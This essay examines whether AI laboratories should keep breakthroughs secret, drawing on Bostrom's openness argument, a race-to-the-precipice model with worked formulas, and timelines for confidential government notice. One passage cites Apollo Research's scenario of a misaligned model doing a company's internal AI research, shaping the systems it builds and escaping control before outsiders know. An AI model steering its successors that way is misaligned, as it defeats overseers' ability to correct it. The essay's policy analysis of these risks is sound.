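While a laboratory keeps a breakthrough secret, its rivals can't use the method, but governments and safety researchers can't prepare for it either. Whether society gains from the delay depends on how the laboratory uses the time and whom it tells.

### The case for secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing methods would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them can build systems close to the best available. With enough such developers, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

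Bostrom was especially concerned about safety work that a developer can do only when the rest of the system is finished. In his example, the controls take six months to design and test. A laboratory four months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead if it stopped to do this work, possibly to someone less careful. With a year's lead, it could finish the controls and still be ahead. A large lead would also let it use a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version.

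Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Bostrom considered this less important, because a little more openness would speed up progress only modestly. He also thought publishing does little harm while advanced AI is far off, since the information will have spread anyway by the time it matters. A developer could therefore publish now and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on its early openness as a commitment to share the benefits.

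The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a stricter rule. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep new research private unless its researchers had a reason to publish it. MIRI was trying to resolve basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and it worried that a better understanding would also help people build more capable ones. It is hard to tell whether the policy did any good. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later concluded that their research had failed, so MIRI may not have had any dangerous results to withhold.

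Cottier gave milder advice in his study of how GPT-3 spread. He thought developers should question whether they were in a race to publish, because the harm from speeding up everyone else's work could outweigh the benefit of publishing first. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18. OpenAI and DeepMind had delayed their papers by months, apparently in part to limit harm, and Cottier thought this had slowed the spread of such models.

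He also recommended guarding the material around a model, such as training software, datasets and details of how to divide the work among chips. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published a similar tool called Megatron-LM, and Meta and EleutherAI built on it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published piece makes the remaining ones easier to produce. A laboratory that hides only its central idea may therefore gain less time than it expects.

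### How competition can make teams less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, which the model picks at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and gets a score:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

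The maximum μ shows how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of full safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the shortcut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

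ε × s × e / μ = ε / n

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when two teams compete and 0.2 when five do, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less on average by making its own project dangerous. Reducing safety still improves its chance of winning as much as before.

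If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To draw level, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if its own success, at that level of risk, would be worth no more to it than the leader's:

s − Δ = s × (1 − e)

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. It would choose 0.6 if its lead were twice as large or the enmity half as strong. This supports Bostrom's argument that a leader can use its lead to make its work safer.

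Armstrong and colleagues also examined a version in which each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

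Knowing more can be dangerous because teams decide how much risk to take based on what they learn. A team that knows only that it is weak will take more risks to make up for it, but it wins only if the others are weak too. When everyone can see the ranking, even a very capable leader cuts back on safety if its closest rival is just behind.

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Sharing information can also make the race safer when both e and μ are low.

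Keeping a method secret can reduce the number of serious competitors, and keeping a result secret stops them from seeing who is ahead. In the table, the first effect matters much more. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 1, going from five teams to two halves the chance of disaster. With five teams, hiding capabilities from rivals barely changes that chance. The safest column is for teams that don't know even their own capability, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that knows it has made a breakthrough.

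These results depend on strong assumptions. The first AI has to be so powerful that coming second is much worse than winning, since teams that would be nearly as happy with a rival's success have little reason to cut corners. Safety precautions also have to slow a team down. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that a system may need some safety to be effective in the real world, in which case a careless team could lose. The model also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly and that nobody outside can help or stop them. It can't show the main drawback of secrecy, because it leaves out the outside researchers who might find a mistake and the governments that might prepare.

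### The case against secrecy

Bostrom himself gives a reason to involve outside experts. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. Outside experts may therefore improve safety work more than they improve performance. They also have less to gain than the developer's own staff from making the system more powerful. If a laboratory used a nine-month lead to work on safety without outside help, it could spend all of it on the wrong problem.

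The laboratory might also use its lead for something else. Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, described two such dangers in an April 2025 report on AI that companies use internally. In one, a company has a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, do its AI research. The model could influence the systems it helps to build, and the company could lose control of them before anyone outside knew they existed. In the other, a small group gains great power from AI that nobody else has, without the government or the public knowing there is anything to restrain.

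Apollo's illustrations don't show how likely either outcome is, but both outcomes depend on the same private lead that Bostrom hopes a careful developer would use for safety work. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that safety researchers already disagreed about openness, and thought many people were right to fear that a few would control the most powerful AI and decide its values.

Secrecy has a long record of failure in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to relying on it back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. They accept that hiding a design makes attacks harder. But developers who rely on this may feel safer than they are, and anyone who finds a hidden flaw can still use it. Publishing flaws pushes developers to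 fix them and teaches other designers what to avoid.

This experience supports openness about safeguards more than openness about training methods. A company that claims its model will refuse to help criminals should let outsiders try to get around the refusals, because it can fix the weaknesses they find. If it published a cheap way to train a dangerous model, more people would know how to train one, and nobody could reverse that.

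### How much warning outsiders get

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finds a method in month 0, uses it internally and releases a product in month 9. A rival matches the result four months later, in month 13. If the laboratory had published the method in month 0, the rival would have matched it in month 4. These intervals are close to those for o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

| | Published at once | Secret until release | Secret, but a government learns in month 1 |
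|---|---|---|---|
| Public learns of the result | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Rival matches the result | Month 4 | Month 13 | Month 13 |
| Public warning before the rival has it | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Government warning before the rival has it | 4 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Finder uses the method without any outsider knowing | 0 months | 9 months | 1 month |

Secrecy delays both the rival and outside preparation by nine months, so only the organization that made the breakthrough has more time to prepare, unless it tells someone.

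Secrecy would give the finder enough time for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example, with seven months to spare. If the finder published openly, the rival would catch up two months before that work was finished. But the finder has little reason to slow down unless it knows that it is ahead, and OpenAI reportedly did not know that it was ahead with o1.

Suppose governments and software companies need ten months after publication to fix the weaknesses that a new hacking model could exploit. If the laboratory publishes at once, they finish in month 10, six months after the rival has the method. If it keeps the method secret until month 9, they finish in month 19, again six months after the rival has it. Secrecy therefore leaves society no better protected against the rival, and exposes it to the laboratory's own mistakes for nine months longer.

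If a government learns in month 1 and can organise the work at full speed, it finishes in month 11, two months before the rival catches up. It would probably work more slowly in secret, because it could involve fewer people. If it worked at half speed until the release and full speed afterwards, it would finish in month 15, two months too late instead of six. Confidential notice can therefore be useful even if secrecy slows the work.

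Secrecy can leave everyone outside the laboratory worse off if the method leaks or a rival rediscovers it. If the method leaks to the rival in month 5 and the rival needs four months to use it, the rival has a working system in month 9, just as the public first hears of the result. The public then has no warning, compared with four months if the laboratory had published at once. Rediscovery has a similar effect. If four rivals each had a 10% yearly rate of finding the method independently, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one found it within nine months would be about one in four.

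### When a small team makes the discovery

Secrecy at the large laboratories affects how likely a small team is to make the decisive discovery. Bostrom gives a simple model in which building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of r a year. A group of n researchers working for y years then has this chance of finding all the ideas:

chance of success = (1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

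Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In an invented example with r = 0.01 and y = 10, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding one missing idea and a group of ten has a 63% chance, which is less than seven times as high. If three ideas are missing, the chances of finding all three are 0.09% and 25%, so the group's chance is almost 300 times as high.

When laboratories publish their methods, a small team may need to add only the last idea rather than work out every method itself. Bostrom concludes that openness could make a small group more likely to gain control of the future if only one final insight is missing and the hardware to use it is already widely available. If compute is the main obstacle, openness instead favours governments and large companies that can afford the compute.

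If a university team does find the last idea, it will probably publish it. Researchers build their reputations on papers, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Suppose the team finds a method in month 0 and posts a paper in month 2. Everyone gets the method on the same day, but the laboratory with the most compute is the first to use it. It tests the method at scale and has a much better model by month 6. The university can't afford such a training run.

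The public had four months' warning but may not have noticed it, because few people can tell which of thousands of papers matters. Even GPT-3 attracted little public interest at first. According to Cottier, OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper and published it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for six weeks, then rose sharply when users began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

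The laboratory could also keep its own test results secret. If it used the new model internally from month 6 until month 15, the public would not learn how important the method was until more than a year after the university published it. The laboratory's lead would be less secure than if it had invented the method itself, since any rival could run the same test. But outsiders would be just as badly informed about the method's importance.

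A method that worked on a few ordinary chips would be more dangerous to publish, because many groups could use it within weeks and nobody could withdraw it. A team that suspected it had such a method would have the best reason to speak to a government before posting the paper, but would be less prepared to do so than a large company, which has lawyers, security staff and contacts among officials.

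### Telling a government or evaluator in confidence

A laboratory can tell outsiders what its system can do without explaining how it built the system. Bostrom points out that governments can plan using information about a developer's capabilities, goals and expectations, without its code. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about the rest of the system. News of capabilities is riskier because it could intensify the race, so a developer might want to share it only with a limited audience.

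In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows time for a repair, as Hall and colleagues explain. The developer can act before attackers know about the flaw, and everyone else affected learns of it when the researcher publishes. An AI company could similarly warn the people who maintain important software before it releases a model that is good at hacking. Other dangers may have no remedy as quick as a software repair, so officials would need to hear about them earlier.

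One objection is that the information could leak. A notice that describes only capabilities can't reveal the method, but it can show rivals that the result is possible, which would speed up their own search. A leak could be particularly harmful if a hostile state learned from it that its opponent was ahead, because the race model suggests that the state might then take more risks to catch up.

The recipient may also have its own interests. An intelligence agency that learned of a powerful hacking model might prefer to use it rather than help others defend themselves. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where to step in. Nationalisation might restrain a reckless company, or it might give a few officials the unchecked power that Apollo fears a few executives could gain. Evaluators have a different problem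 if the laboratory pays them and decides what they can publish, as some embedded evaluators have found. Another objection is that the public should have a say in decisions this important, and can't if only experts and officials know.

Finally, officials may not understand what they learn or act on it. No government laboratory directly took part in any of the GPT-3-like projects that Cottier studied, and he guessed this was partly because governments couldn't attract the right people. A lack of expertise is less of a concern now that Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. But an agency may still do little with a breakthrough it knows about. GCHQ, for example, made little use of public-key cryptography while it alone had it.

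Sharing the information with more than one body would reduce dependence on any single one but create more chances for a leak. Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral party that monitors progress at several organisations and helps them coordinate at critical points. Such a party could discover that two laboratories had the same secret method and that neither had the lead it thought it had. It would need the trust of both laboratories, and probably of both governments if the laboratories were in different countries.

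A deadline for telling the public would limit the harm from a recipient that did nothing or kept the capability for itself. In the timeline above, a deadline at month 6 would move the public announcement three months earlier. The rival would then catch up in month 10 instead of month 13, so the finder would have three months less for safety work. A government working at half speed until the announcement would finish preparing three and a half months after the rival had the method, instead of two. The deadline is therefore worth setting only if there is a real danger that the laboratory or the government would misuse the secret.
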